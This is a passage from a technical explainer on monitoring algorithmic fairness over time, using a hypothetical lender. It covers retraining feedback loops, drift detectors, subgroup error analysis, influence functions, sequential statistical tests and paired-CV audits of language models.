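Retraining can build one model's mistakes into the next. To give every applicant a label, for example, the lender might record everyone it refused as "defaulted". Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) warn in *Fighting Sampling Bias* that a similar shortcut, a form of reject inference that compares the old model's scores with a cutoff, can carry the old model's errors into the new one.

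In the lender's first month, 3,600 of group A's 8,000 applicants (45%) and 756 of group B's 2,000 (37.8%) would be labelled "repaid". The gap is 7.2 points, although the groups' true repayment rates differ by only 4.8. The new model learns to overestimate how often people with the postcodes and employers common in group B default. It gives them lower scores and refuses more of them, and these refusals enter the next training set as further defaults.

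How fast the gap grows depends on the model. The table assumes that each retraining widens the gap in selection rates by a quarter, that group A's selection rate stays at 50%, and that 90% of approved borrowers continue to repay.

| | Group B's selection rate | Change since the last model | Impact ratio | Label gap in the next training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.0% | | 0.84 | 7.2 points |
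| First retraining | 40.0% | −2.0 points | 0.80 | 9.0 points |
| Second retraining | 37.5% | −2.5 points | 0.75 | 11.3 points |
| Third retraining | 34.4% | −3.1 points | 0.69 | 14.1 points |

Nobody's ability to repay has changed, but the impact ratio has fallen well below the four-fifths threshold. Suppose the lender compares each batch of decisions with the previous one and investigates if group B's selection rate changes by at least 5 points. No single change is that large, so the check never raises an alarm. Lowering the limit to 2 points would cause false alarms, because with 2,000 applicants a month the rate can differ by about 3 points between two months by chance. A comparison with the original model would show a fall of 7.6 points after the third retraining.

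*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) describes detectors that compare the current window of data with the one just before it (a moving reference) and detectors that compare every window with data from before any drift (a fixed reference). Gradual change causes trouble for detectors that track errors. *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (2026) notes that a standard one, the Drift Detection Method, "can struggle with very slow, gradual drifts". Larger windows reduce noise but delay detection. In *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (2024), a detector with a window of five batches responded some time after the drift began.

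A fixed reference measures only change, so it can't reveal a disparity that existed at launch. It also becomes outdated as the economy changes. The lender could reasonably use both references and also set an absolute limit on the gap.

Applicants' behaviour can create a loop too. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* distinguishes five kinds of feedback, including a sampling loop in which members of a group stop applying because the system has refused so many of them. Its example is non-native speakers who abandon a product that works badly for them, which leaves even less data for improving it. Selection rates can miss this loop, because group B's rate would rise if only its strongest applicants kept applying. Class imbalance would reveal it, rising from 0.6 to 0.78 if group B's applications fell by half.

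Much of the research on feedback loops concerns policing. Police record more crime where they patrol, so software trained on those records sends officers back to the same areas. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2017) proved in a mathematical model that police can keep returning to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate. Adding resident-reported crimes to the data weakened the loop but did not remove it.

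*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of patrols using Baltimore's crime records. It compared PredPol, a predictive system, with two versions of hot-spots policing, which sends officers to areas with the most recorded crime. Each day the software placed 40 or 400 officers, who detected some of the real crimes nearby, and those detections were added to the next day's data. In some settings, the data also included crimes reported by residents.

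PredPol had the smallest average difference in police presence between Black and white neighbourhoods in five of eight settings, but the researchers conclude that it amplified bias faster and could do worse over a longer period. Which method amplified bias fastest depended on the measure. The racial gap in police presence grew fastest under a version of hot-spots policing in five settings. In some settings the software sent more police to white neighbourhoods, the opposite of what earlier studies had found, so a monitor should watch for gaps in both directions. The simulation assumed that every officer was equally likely to detect a crime and every crime equally likely to be reported, and probably neither is true of real policing.

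A system designed for long-term fairness may not stay fair. In one of the lending simulations by Valdrighi and colleagues, the disparity produced by such a method rose from 0.05 to 0.08.

### Finding where the errors concentrate

Once a disparity appears, the lender can look for the subgroup it affects most. *HiBug2* (2025) describes why this is difficult: the number of possible subgroups grows rapidly as the search combines more traits. With ten traits of four values each, there are 8,440 subgroups defined by up to three traits. If the lender tested them all at the usual 5% significance level, about 420 would look unusual by chance.

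A common solution is to search one half of the data and test the finding on the other half. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) builds this into a method called SHIFT. The user chooses the smallest subgroup and the smallest rise in errors worth investigating. SHIFT then looks for a subgroup that exceeds both limits and tests whether a change in one or a few inputs can explain the rise.

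SHIFT separates two reasons why errors might increase. The applicants may have changed, or the outcomes of similar applicants may have changed:

change in average error = [E₁(Z₀) − E₀(Z₀)] + E₁(Z₁ − Z₀)

Z₀ is the model's error rate at launch for people with a given set of facts, and Z₁ is that rate now. E₀ averages over the applicants at launch, and E₁ averages over today's applicants.

Suppose 80% of group B's applicants were salaried at launch, with an error rate of 20%, and the other 20% were self-employed, with an error rate of 40%. The group's average error rate was 24%. Now 40% are self-employed and their error rate is 50%, while the rate for salaried applicants is still 20%, so the average is 32%. With the new mix of applicants and the old error rates, it would have been 28%. The change in applicants accounts for 4 percentage points of the rise, and worse predictions for self-employed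 people account for the other 4.

Singh and colleagues tested SHIFT on a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly. When they moved the model from an academic hospital to one that serves poorer patients, accuracy fell by 6.1% on average but by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 41.8% of the patients. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency visits. The researchers found that the two hospitals extracted this number from their records differently, which explained part of the drop. After they corrected the extraction, the change in population no longer caused a significant drop in any subgroup.

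The method can miss real changes. In simulations with 8,000 cases from each setting, SHIFT detected a change in outcomes within a subgroup 56% of the time and a change in population 94% of the time. The better of the two rival tests detected them 26% and 46% of the time. The lender would have much less data for group B, since it makes only 840 new loans to that group each month and then has to wait for their outcomes.

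Changes in selection rates are easier to split by cause because they can be measured without outcomes. If the model and the threshold haven't changed, any change in the selection rate must come from the applicants or the data feed, because the same inputs still get the same scores. After a retraining, the lender can run today's applications through the original model. Group B's selection rate fell from 42% to 34.4% over three retrainings. If the original model would approve 41% of today's Group B applicants, 1 percentage point of the fall comes from the applicants and 6.6 from the new model.

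Other methods compare groups directly. Blau and Fariha (2025) introduced ExDis in *Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends*. It looks for the parts of a dataset where the gap between two groups is largest or reversed, and for factors that cause the gap. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) compares a program's decisions on matched pairs of people and uses a decision tree to describe where the decisions differ. For the lender, the tree might produce a rule such as "income below $30,000 and less than two years in the job". But if the people in a pair differ only in their recorded group, this approach can't detect bias in a model that uses postcode and never receives the group.

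### Tracing errors to training cases

To find out whether one past loan contributed to an error, the lender could delete it, retrain the model and see whether the error shrinks. With 100,000 past loans, that would take 100,000 retrainings. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model:

influence of training case j on new case k ≈ −∇L(k) × H⁻¹ × ∇L(j)

L, the loss, measures how wrong the model's prediction is for a case. Its gradient, ∇L, shows how the loss changes as each of the model's internal settings changes. H, the Hessian, measures how quickly the gradient over the training data changes as the settings change, which determines how far one extra case can move them. A positive result means giving the training case more weight would make the new prediction worse.

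Suppose the training data has ten people with identical facts. Six repaid and four defaulted, and the model predicts their average, 0.6. A new applicant with the same facts gets a loan and repays, so the prediction was 0.4 too low. If the loss is half the squared error, H equals 1. The influence of a past default is −(−0.4) × 0.6 = 0.24, and that of a past repayment is −(−0.4) × (−0.4) = −0.16. Dividing 0.24 by the ten cases gives an estimate that deleting one default would reduce the loss by 0.024. Actually deleting it and recalculating the average reduces the loss by 0.0244.

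The estimate is less exact for large models, where computing the full Hessian is impractical. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli, 2026) tested simplified versions by planting errors in two datasets. In the easy test, the researchers relabelled 20% of the handwritten nines as fours and trained a model to tell the two digits apart. They averaged each training picture's influence over all the test pictures that the model got wrong. A cutoff on this score caught almost 90% of the false labels and flagged only 0.40% of the correct ones. The flagged pictures included about 1,070 real errors and 40 false alarms, so a human reviewer would spend little time on correct labels.

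The method did much worse on chest X-rays. The researchers changed 20% of the positive labels for fluid around the lungs to negative. These false labels still tended to have higher scores, but their scores overlapped much more with those of correct labels. For one misclassified X-ray, three of the ten most harmful training images had false labels. Jørgensen and colleagues consider this more than chance would produce, but the evidence is weak, because a random ten would include three or more about a third of the time if one in five training images had a false label. The researchers suggest that the method may have done worse because they calculated the Hessian for only the model's last layer.

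Both tests planted errors at random within one class. Real bias follows a pattern, such as harsher ratings for women, and may be harder to find. The method also starts from test cases that the model got wrong, so it needs accurate test labels. If the same biased raters labelled the test cases, the model's biased predictions would count as correct and the method would not trace them.

Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, compared several scores of this kind. Self-influence, the effect of a training case on the model's prediction for that case, was effective at finding wrong labels. None of the scores could find anomalies (cases unusual in themselves), so influence methods don't replace validity checks. Some scores came out at zero because positive and negative effects cancelled out.

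Adding up influence across a group can mislead for a similar reason. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) shows that totals can hide structure within the group, and it warns against treating the estimates as definitive evidence about individual cases. The lender could use these estimates to decide which loan files to read first, then confirm a suspicion by correcting the labels and retraining. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) presents an audit based on altering the training data, and suggests that influence estimates could help choose which cases to alter.

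### Labels that are consistently wrong

None of these checks can detect a label that consistently measures the wrong thing. The hospital algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness had this fault. Cost records can be complete, within range and stable from year to year. Influence scores would not single out any faulty cases, because every label correctly recorded what a patient's care had cost.

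The lender could have the same problem with the label "defaulted". Suppose it records a default when staff send an account to debt collectors, and staff usually give customers in group A a month longer to pay than customers in group B. Borrowers from the two groups who miss the same payments could then get different labels. The model would learn to rate group B as riskier, and later defaults would appear to confirm this because the same staff record them.

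To discover this, the lender needs a second measure that doesn't depend on the staff's decisions. Among borrowers who have missed three payments, it could compare how often each group's accounts are labelled "defaulted". Obermeyer and colleagues found the hospital algorithm's bias in a similar way, by comparing patients' scores with their chronic illnesses. A program can do the arithmetic, but someone has to suspect the label first and know what to compare it with.

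## Deciding when a disparity should raise an alarm

Suppose group B's selection rate falls to 39% one month while group A's stays at 50%. The impact ratio is now 0.78, just below the four-fifths threshold. Selection rates vary from month to month even when nothing has changed, so the lender first needs to know whether chance could explain the gap.

### A test for two selection rates

The two-proportion z-test divides the gap by its standard error, which is the amount the gap typically varies by chance:

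z = (p_A − p_B) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)]

Here p_A and p_B are the two selection rates, n_A and n_B are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. The lender approved 4,780 of 10,000 applicants, so p is 0.478 and the standard error is 0.0125. The gap of 0.11 gives a z of 8.8. If both groups had the same underlying chance of approval, z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only 5% of the time, and a value of 8.8 would practically never occur.

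A single branch with 100 applications, 20 of them from group B, and the same selection rates would have a standard error ten times larger and a z of only 0.9. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this big about 38% of the time. The branch may be treating group B exactly as the whole company does, but it has too few applicants for the test to confirm that. It would need about 1,000 applications, or ten months' worth, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 11 points.

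A non-significant result from a small group is therefore weak evidence of fairness. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, audited simulated clinical models for 16 diseases across 15 patient traits, such as income and insurance. The number of diseases in which a trait showed a significant disparity correlated at 0.56 with the size of the gap in error rates. The correlation rose to 0.78 when they divided each gap by the smallest gap detectable in the data. It would help if the lender printed the smallest detectable gap, about 35 points at the branch, beside every result. Comparing error rates takes even more data, because only applicants who would repay count towards a true-positive rate.

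Small groups can also produce large gaps by chance, particularly if a monitor reports the difference between the best-treated and worst-treated of many groups. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* gives an example from COMPAS, where the test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American. One model's gap in error rates was 1.000, the largest possible. Leaving out groups with fewer than 30 people reduced it to 0.296. But a minimum group size leaves the smallest groups unchecked, so it seems better to combine several months of their data.

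### Evidence of a gap and the size of a gap

A large z is strong evidence that a gap exists, but it doesn't mean the gap is large. If the lender had a million applications in the same proportions, a gap of 0.3 points would give a z of 2.4, although the impact ratio would be 0.99. A passing ratio also doesn't prove that there is no gap. In the lender's first month, group B's ratio of 0.84 satisfied the four-fifths rule, but z was 6.4.

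The z of 8.8 also doesn't show that the true impact ratio is below 0.8, because that test compares the gap with zero. To test the ratio, the lender must compare group B's 39% with 40%, which is four-fifths of group A's rate. The shortfall is 1 point with a standard error of 1.2 points, so z is about 0.85. The gap between the two groups is real, but the true ratio could easily be on either side of 0.8.

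An alarm should therefore require both a gap large enough to matter and strong evidence that the gap is real. The lender has to use judgment to decide how large a gap matters, because statistics can help only with assessing the evidence.

### Why repeated tests mislead

Suppose the groups' true selection rates are equal and the lender runs the z-test every month at the 5% level. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

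1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

If a fair system is tested every month at the 5% significance level, using new data each time, the chance of at least one false alarm over three years is 84%. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) measured the same problem on credit, census and insurance data in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*. They ran a standard test on a batch of decisions and, if it found nothing, collected another batch and tested again. In some settings this raised a false alarm more than half the time.

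The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 5% among the tests. With twelve tests, each has a level of 0.42% and needs a z of about 2.9 to raise an alarm. But the lender has to know the number of tests in advance, and monitoring has no planned end. Chugg and colleagues therefore also tried halving the level each time, starting at 2.5%, so that the total never exceeds 5%. By the twelfth batch the level is 0.0012%, and only a very large gap can raise an alarm.

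Another weakness of monthly tests is that each one uses only that month's data. Several slightly bad months in a row may be strong evidence of a disparity even if no single month is.

### Adding up small changes

Factories have long used control charts to tell whether a machine is drifting out of adjustment. A chart plots a measurement over time and signals when it crosses a limit. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the deviations from a target:

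S_now = max(0, S_before + x − μ − k)

Here x is the latest measurement, μ is the target and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The chart raises an alarm when the running total S exceeds a limit, h. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024), common settings are half a standard deviation for k and four standard deviations for h. A second total, with the signs reversed, detects falls.

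The lender's gap was 8 points at launch. With 10,000 applications a month, the monthly gap has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so k is 0.6 and h is 4.8. Suppose a retraining raises the true gap to 10 points.

| Month | Measured gap | Gap minus 8.6 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 10.3 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 9.8 | 1.2 | 5.3 (alarm) |

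No single month is significantly different from the launch figure, since that would take a gap of about 10.4 points. The chart still raises an alarm in the fourth month because it adds the months together. Taking the maximum with zero keeps a run of good months from pushing the total below zero, which could hide a later problem.

The target matters as much as the limit, because a chart that uses the launch gap as its target can't detect a disparity that existed at launch. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* uses an absolute target. Its chart adds up any excess of the selection-rate gap over 0.11 (a conventional limit of 0.1 plus a slack of 0.01) and raises an alarm when the total passes 0.1. In a test on 21 corrected models with a simulated relapse, the chart flagged nine within two steps of deployment because the correction had never brought their gaps below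 0.1. It flagged five others seven or eight steps into the relapse and never flagged the remaining seven, including one whose gap peaked near 0.13 but didn't stay high long enough to trigger an alarm. For the lender, this chart would never flag a steady gap of 11 points but would flag a steady gap of 12.5 points in seven months.

A chart can also track error rates. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (Kundu, Doo and colleagues, 2025) applies CUSUM to measures such as sensitivity, the share of suspicious mammograms that the model catches. It estimates each measure's normal mean and standard deviation from batches of training data, then simulates a shift by adding or removing patients from one subgroup halfway through. It reports that the chart found drifts quickly. But the simulation changed the mix of patients, so an alarm could mean that the hospital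 was seeing more patients from a group on which the model performs poorly, even if its performance on each group had not changed.

Charts of outcome data can also be misleading if people act on the model's predictions. Suppose staff offer payment plans to borrowers whom the model rates as risky, and more of them repay as a result. The model then looks less accurate than it was. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) explains that a chart that ignores such effects can raise alarms too often or too rarely. It proposes weighting each case according to how likely it was to receive the treatment it got. The lender can do this only if it records who was offered help and why.

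### A window that changes its length

CUSUM needs a target. An alternative called ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, compares recent data with older data and works out for itself how far back to look. It keeps a window of past values, such as 1 for each approval in group B and 0 for each refusal. As new decisions arrive, it splits the window into an older and a newer part at many different points and compares their averages. If the averages differ by more than a limit at any split, ADWIN signals a change and discards the older part. Otherwise the window keeps growing. The limit is

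√[(1/2m) × ln(4n/δ)], where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

The older part has n₀ values, the newer part has n₁, n is their sum, and δ is the accepted risk of a false signal.

Suppose the window holds 2,000 decisions with a selection rate of 42%, and a broken data feed cuts group B's rate to 30%. With δ at 5%, the limit falls below the 12-point difference after about 550 new decisions, or a little over eight days. Smaller changes take far longer to detect. For a fall from 42% to 39%, ADWIN would need about 16,000 decisions on each side of the split, or eight months of decisions before the change and another eight months after it.

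ADWIN suits sudden faults better than slow ones. If the lender runs it only on group B, a signal doesn't prove a disparity, because approvals may have fallen for everyone in a recession. The lender should run it on both groups, or on the gap between them. The lender also needs to store the launch figures separately, because ADWIN uses the new selection rate as its baseline once it has discarded the old data.

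### Betting against fairness

Chugg and colleagues offer a test that the lender can check after every decision, and stop at any time, without raising the risk of a false alarm. They describe it as a game in which a sceptic who thinks the system is unfair starts with $1 and bets on pairs of applicants, one from each group. Her bets break even on average if the system is fair, so if her money grows, that is evidence of unfairness.

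After each pair, her money is multiplied by

1 + λ × (decision for A − decision for B)

Each decision is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. The stake, λ, is the share of her money that she bets on the applicant from group A doing better, and she must choose it before seeing the decisions. With a stake of 0.2, the game might go as follows.

| Pair | Applicant from A | Applicant from B | Multiplier | Her money |
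|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approved | Refused | 1.2 | $1.20 |
| 2 | Approved | Approved | 1.0 | $1.20 |
| 3 | Refused | Approved | 0.8 | $0.96 |
| 4 | Approved | Refused | 1.2 | $1.15 |
| 5 | Approved | Refused | 1.2 | $1.38 |

The alarm sounds when she has $20. In a game that breaks even on average, and in which she can't go into debt, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20, a result called Ville's inequality. Because this bound covers the whole game, the test is valid whenever she stops. For a 1% risk of a false alarm, the threshold would be $100.

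At selection rates of 50% and 39%, a sceptic who stakes about 20% of her money on each pair would reach $20 after roughly 250 pairs. The lender receives 2,000 applications a month from group B, so this would take about four days. The small branch would need a year. In practice the test is somewhat slower because nobody knows the best stake at first. Chugg and colleagues start the stake at zero and adjust it after each pair, capping it at half her money in either direction.

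This version tests for any gap, but the lender already knows it has one. To test for a gap larger than the lender tolerates, the sceptic subtracts the tolerated gap from the difference in each pair. She splits her dollar between two games, one for each direction, and the alarm sounds when either has multiplied its starting money by 40. If the lender tolerates the 8-point gap it had at launch and the true gap is 11 points, detection takes about 4,000 pairs, or two months. The waiting time is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the excess over the tolerance, so the test is very slow when the tolerance is just below the true gap.

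In the experiments, the betting test kept false alarms at or below the chosen level and was almost always the fastest test at any given false-alarm rate. When the researchers switched from a fair model to an unfair one after 400 rounds, the betting test still kept to its limit, but the repeated tests with halved levels sometimes exceeded a false-alarm rate of 10%, the highest allowed. The betting test guarantees detection only if the gap persists, so it may miss a gap that closes after a few weeks.

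### Monitors from formal verification

Computer scientists who work on formal verification try to prove that a program has a certain property. This is often impractical for a large learned model, so some of them write monitors that check the property as the system runs.

In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025) use coin tosses to explain what such a monitor can establish. We can count the share of heads so far, but we can only estimate whether the coin is fair, and that requires an assumption about how the coin may change. Without one, no record is long enough to establish the coin's long-run average, because a coin that has only ever landed on tails might switch to heads tomorrow. Similarly, the lender can count last month's approvals exactly, but it must make an assumption to conclude that the model treats the groups differently.

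*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the system behaves like a Markov chain, in which the next event depends only on the current one and the probabilities stay fixed. In its lending example, an applicant arrives from one of two groups, the bank approves or refuses the loan, and the borrower repays or defaults. The monitor isn't given the probabilities, so after each event it estimates the gap between the groups as an interval, such as 5 to 17 points, with a confidence level.

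The guarantee can be pointwise or uniform. With a pointwise guarantee, the interval has a 95% chance of containing the true gap at any chosen moment. Over an unlimited period, though, it will almost certainly miss the gap at some point, just as repeated z-tests eventually raise a false alarm. A uniform guarantee gives a 95% chance that the interval contains the true gap at every moment, including all future ones, but it requires a wider interval. By the paper's formulas, after one month the lender would know its gap to within about 6 points with the pointwise guarantee and 14 points with the uniform one. With a measured gap of 11 points, the lender could not use the uniform interval to rule out equal treatment until the second month. The betting test would probably raise an alarm sooner, but it doesn't estimate the size of the gap.

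The monitors run quickly. In simulations on a 2017 laptop, an update took 13 microseconds for the gap in selection rates and 54 for the most complex measure. They are much less practical when part of the system is hidden. In one test, the monitor had access to each applicant's group and the decision but not the credit score or other hidden facts, and it had to rely on a very cautious assumption about how long the system's past continues to affect its behavior. Henzinger and colleagues calculate that estimating the gap in approval rates to within 10 points would take about a trillion observations, which a lender would need millions of years to collect.

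Fixed probabilities are a strong assumption for lending, because a loan's outcome can change the borrower's credit score. A default lowers the score, which lowers the group's average. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor for this case that tracks the gap between two groups' average credit scores. The monitor works without access to the bank's policy. It does require a rule for how each event changes the average, which a real lender would seldom know exactly. In the paper's example, a repayment adds 1 point to one person's score and so adds 1/N to the average of a group of N people.

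### Writing a fairness rule for a stream of decisions

Someone still has to specify what the monitor measures. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) uses RTLola, a language for writing rules about streams of data. Its main example checks whether COMPAS gave high-risk scores to the same share of reoffenders in each group. The monitor opens a record when a court screens a defendant, then adds any new offence to that record. After 730 days it adds the case to the totals for the defendant's group and closes the record. Once a day it compares the groups' rates and raises an alarm if the highest and lowest differ by more than 0.1.

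Early figures swing wildly, so the monitor starts from a prior belief about the rate:

estimate = (approvals + prior × confidence) / (applicants + confidence)

With a prior of 0.5 and a confidence of 24, the monitor behaves as if it had already recorded 24 applicants, 12 of them approved. One refusal then moves the estimate from 50% to 48% instead of to zero. In a simulated hiring process with these settings, the monitor raised no alarms when the employer accepted half of both men and women. When the employer accepted 50% of men and 20% of women, it raised alarms continually from about the 85th time step.

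The prior also hides gaps in small groups. At the lender's branch, where the selection rates are 50% and 39%, the same settings would give estimates of 50% and 45%, shrinking the gap from 11 points to 5. The formula also doesn't give a known false-alarm rate. Baumeister and colleagues suggest choosing the settings by simulation. They generated 2,000 rounds of university seminar assignments and counted alarms under different methods of allocating places. With a threshold of 0.1 and a confidence of 80, random allocation set off 187 times as many alarms as a method designed to equalise acceptance rates, but with a confidence of 30 it set off only about 6 times as many.

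They also replayed the COMPAS records from Broward County, Florida. For the first two years the monitor could not assess false positives, because a defendant counts as not reoffending only after two years without a new offence. After that, it detected the racial gap in less than a month. The researchers argue that two years is short compared with the life of such a system, but many defendants would have received scores in the meantime.

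The RTLola monitor was also faster than two databases doing the same calculations, one of which took more than 100 seconds to process 500 applicants on one measure. The speed would matter for a large online platform, but the lender gets an application about every four minutes, so a slow database would probably be good enough.

The original COMPAS rule took 30 lines of code. In *FairMon* (2026), Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues added commands for probabilities to the language, which cut it to 13. A rule about selection rates now fits on one line:

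trigger abs(approved.prob(given: groupA) − approved.prob(given: groupB)) > 0.1

The user can add a prior or restrict the calculation to a recent period. Without that restriction, the monitor averages over the whole history, so after several years a new disparity would barely change the figure.

The researchers also ran FairMon on real decisions. The EU requires large online platforms to report each content moderation decision to a public database, and they examined the Google Play Store's reports for December 2025. The store consistently automated more than 90% of its decisions on Italian and English content. For German the share often fell below 80%, but it approached 100% at weekends. The researchers suggest that a shortage of moderators fluent in some languages may explain the difference. The tool shows the gap, but not whether the automated decisions were worse or whether the content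 differed.

### Many groups and many branches

A lender that compares ten groups has the problem of repeated testing within a single month. If it tests each group at the 5% level and no disparities exist, it should expect an average of one false alarm every two months. The Bonferroni correction would lower the level for each test to 0.5%, which makes real disparities easy to miss.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false. The lender sorts its p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit of 5% times its rank divided by the number of tests. It finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, then flags that group and every group with a smaller p-value. Suppose the five smallest p-values are as follows and the other five are above 0.2.

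| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.025 |

The tests would flag five groups without correction, one with the Bonferroni correction and four with Benjamini–Hochberg. Roy and colleagues used this correction when testing 16 diseases against 15 traits, because 240 uncorrected tests would produce about 12 false alarms by chance. It covers only one round of testing, so a lender that repeats the tests every month also needs a way to limit false alarms across rounds.

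The betting test can handle many groups and repeated checks together. The sceptic divides her dollar among ten games, one for each group, and raises an alarm about a group when its game has multiplied its starting money by 200 instead of 20. Her money grows exponentially when a gap is real, so reaching the higher threshold takes only about 1.8 times as long, or 440 pairs instead of 250. With 100 games it takes about 630 pairs.

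Branches need different treatment because their data can be combined. Suppose the lender's 10,000 applications come from 100 branches like the small one above. Each branch has a z of about 0.9, so few would stand out. But if the disparity is in the same direction at every branch, adding their z-values and dividing by the square root of 100 gives 8.8, the same as for the whole company.

Pooling applicants from all branches can create a gap between groups that exists in no single branch, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. Suppose one branch of a lender approves 60% of applicants from both groups and another approves 30%. If 80% of group A but only 30% of group B apply to the lenient branch, the overall approval rates are 54% and 39%. The lender should compare the groups within each branch first and then combine the differences. It should still check the overall gap, since it may have no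 good reason to be stricter in the places where group B lives.

Checking one trait at a time can also hide a disparity. Suppose a lender approves 60% of men and 40% of women in group A, and 40% of men and 60% of women in group B. If the four subgroups are the same size, men and women both have a selection rate of 50%, and so do groups A and B. Only a check of the combinations would reveal the 20-point differences. But the number of combinations grows quickly as traits are added, and checking more of them produces more false alarms.

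Roy and colleagues avoided this by choosing three combinations in advance. That limits the number of tests but misses disparities in combinations that nobody thought to check. The alternative is to search one month's decisions for the subgroup with the largest disparity, then test only that subgroup on the next month's decisions. That test needs no correction for the number of subgroups searched.

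### Choosing the limit

Tightening any limit shortens the delay in detecting a change but causes more false alarms. *Statistical process monitoring of artificial neural networks* (2022) explains that engineers measure both by the average run length, the average time until a chart raises an alarm. The average run length should be long when nothing has changed and short when something has. The table compares four rules for the lender's monthly gap, assuming that the gap is normally distributed and independent from month to month, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points.

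| Rule | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a lasting 1.2-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly test at the 5% level | 20 months | 6 months |
| Monthly test with a limit of three standard deviations | 370 months | 44 months |
| CUSUM with a limit of four standard deviations | 168 months | 8 months |
| CUSUM with a limit of five standard deviations | 465 months | 10 months |

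Making the monthly test stricter nearly eliminates false alarms, but a small disparity then takes almost four years to detect. CUSUM achieves a similar reduction with a few months' extra delay, so it is the better choice for small, lasting changes.

To choose between the two CUSUM limits, the lender can compare the cost of a pointless investigation with the harm from an undetected fault. A 1.2-point rise in the gap means about 24 more refusals a month in group B. The higher limit delays detection by two months, which adds 48 refusals per fault, or an average of two a month if such a fault occurs every two years. In return, the lender avoids one false alarm about every 22 years. The higher limit is worth it only if avoiding a pointless investigation justifies 500 unwarranted refusals, which seems unlikely.

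The answer could change if each of the 100 branches had its own chart. The lower limit would then produce a false alarm at one branch or another about every seven weeks, and staff might stop taking alarms seriously. A fault in one branch would also affect far fewer people than a company-wide fault. The lender might reasonably use the lower limit for the company as a whole and the higher one for individual branches.

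These calculations depend on knowing how much the gap normally varies, which may be hard to estimate. When Roy and colleagues tested CUSUM on simulated patients, false alarms and missed shifts depended much more on the random sample of patients than on the disease. A limit tuned on one sample did not work reliably on another. The lender should therefore test its limit on several periods from its decision log. For each period, it should count the false alarms in the unchanged data, then add an artificial disparity and count the months until the alarm is raised.

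## Monitoring language models that screen people or write text

The alarms described so far need a number for every case, such as 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text instead. Suppose the lender uses one to rank job applicants' CVs, summarise loan files for its officers and answer customers' questions. Only the ranking produces something like a selection rate. A summary that describes one applicant as "capable" and another as "accomplished" might influence a loan officer, but it contains no approval to count. The same request can also produce different answers, because a language model's word choice is usually partly random. The lender probably rents the model from a provider, which can change it at any time.

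One advantage of text is that the lender can edit it. The lender can change only the name on a CV and see whether the model's answer changes, whereas with ordinary lending figures it has to guess whether applicants from two groups were really alike.

### Paired CVs

In a paired-input test, the lender makes two copies of a CV that differ only in the name or another signal of group membership, such as an award from a women's professional association. It asks the model either to score each copy separately or to pick the better of the two. To monitor the model over time, the lender stores the pairs and reruns them on a schedule, with the usual correction for repeated testing.

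In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) built pairs of CVs from 186 real job adverts. Language models extracted the required and preferred qualifications from each advert and wrote a basic CV that met only the requirements. For equally qualified pairs, they reworded the CV and added different group signals to the two copies. For unequally qualified pairs, they removed one to three required qualifications or added one to three preferred ones. The researchers checked 80 pairs by hand and removed four that had minor errors.

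The unequal pairs matter because a model that can't judge CVs may look fair. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) audited eight AI platforms and found that several of those that appeared relatively unbiased couldn't tell relevant experience from irrelevant experience. Castleman and colleagues tested models on CVs written by Claude. When the CVs differed by one qualification, GPT-4o mini picked the stronger one 50% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 did so 87% of the time. Most models' errors were refusals to choose rather than wrong choices. GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4 are now old, and newer and larger models generally did better.

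When two applicants are equally qualified, the model should decline to choose. Most models still picked someone in more than 10% of these pairs, sometimes citing "better formatting" when the formats were similar. When forced to choose, the models tended to pick white men least often, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. The lender should test the model with the same instructions it uses in practice, because a model that would otherwise declare a tie can favor one group when ties are forbidden.

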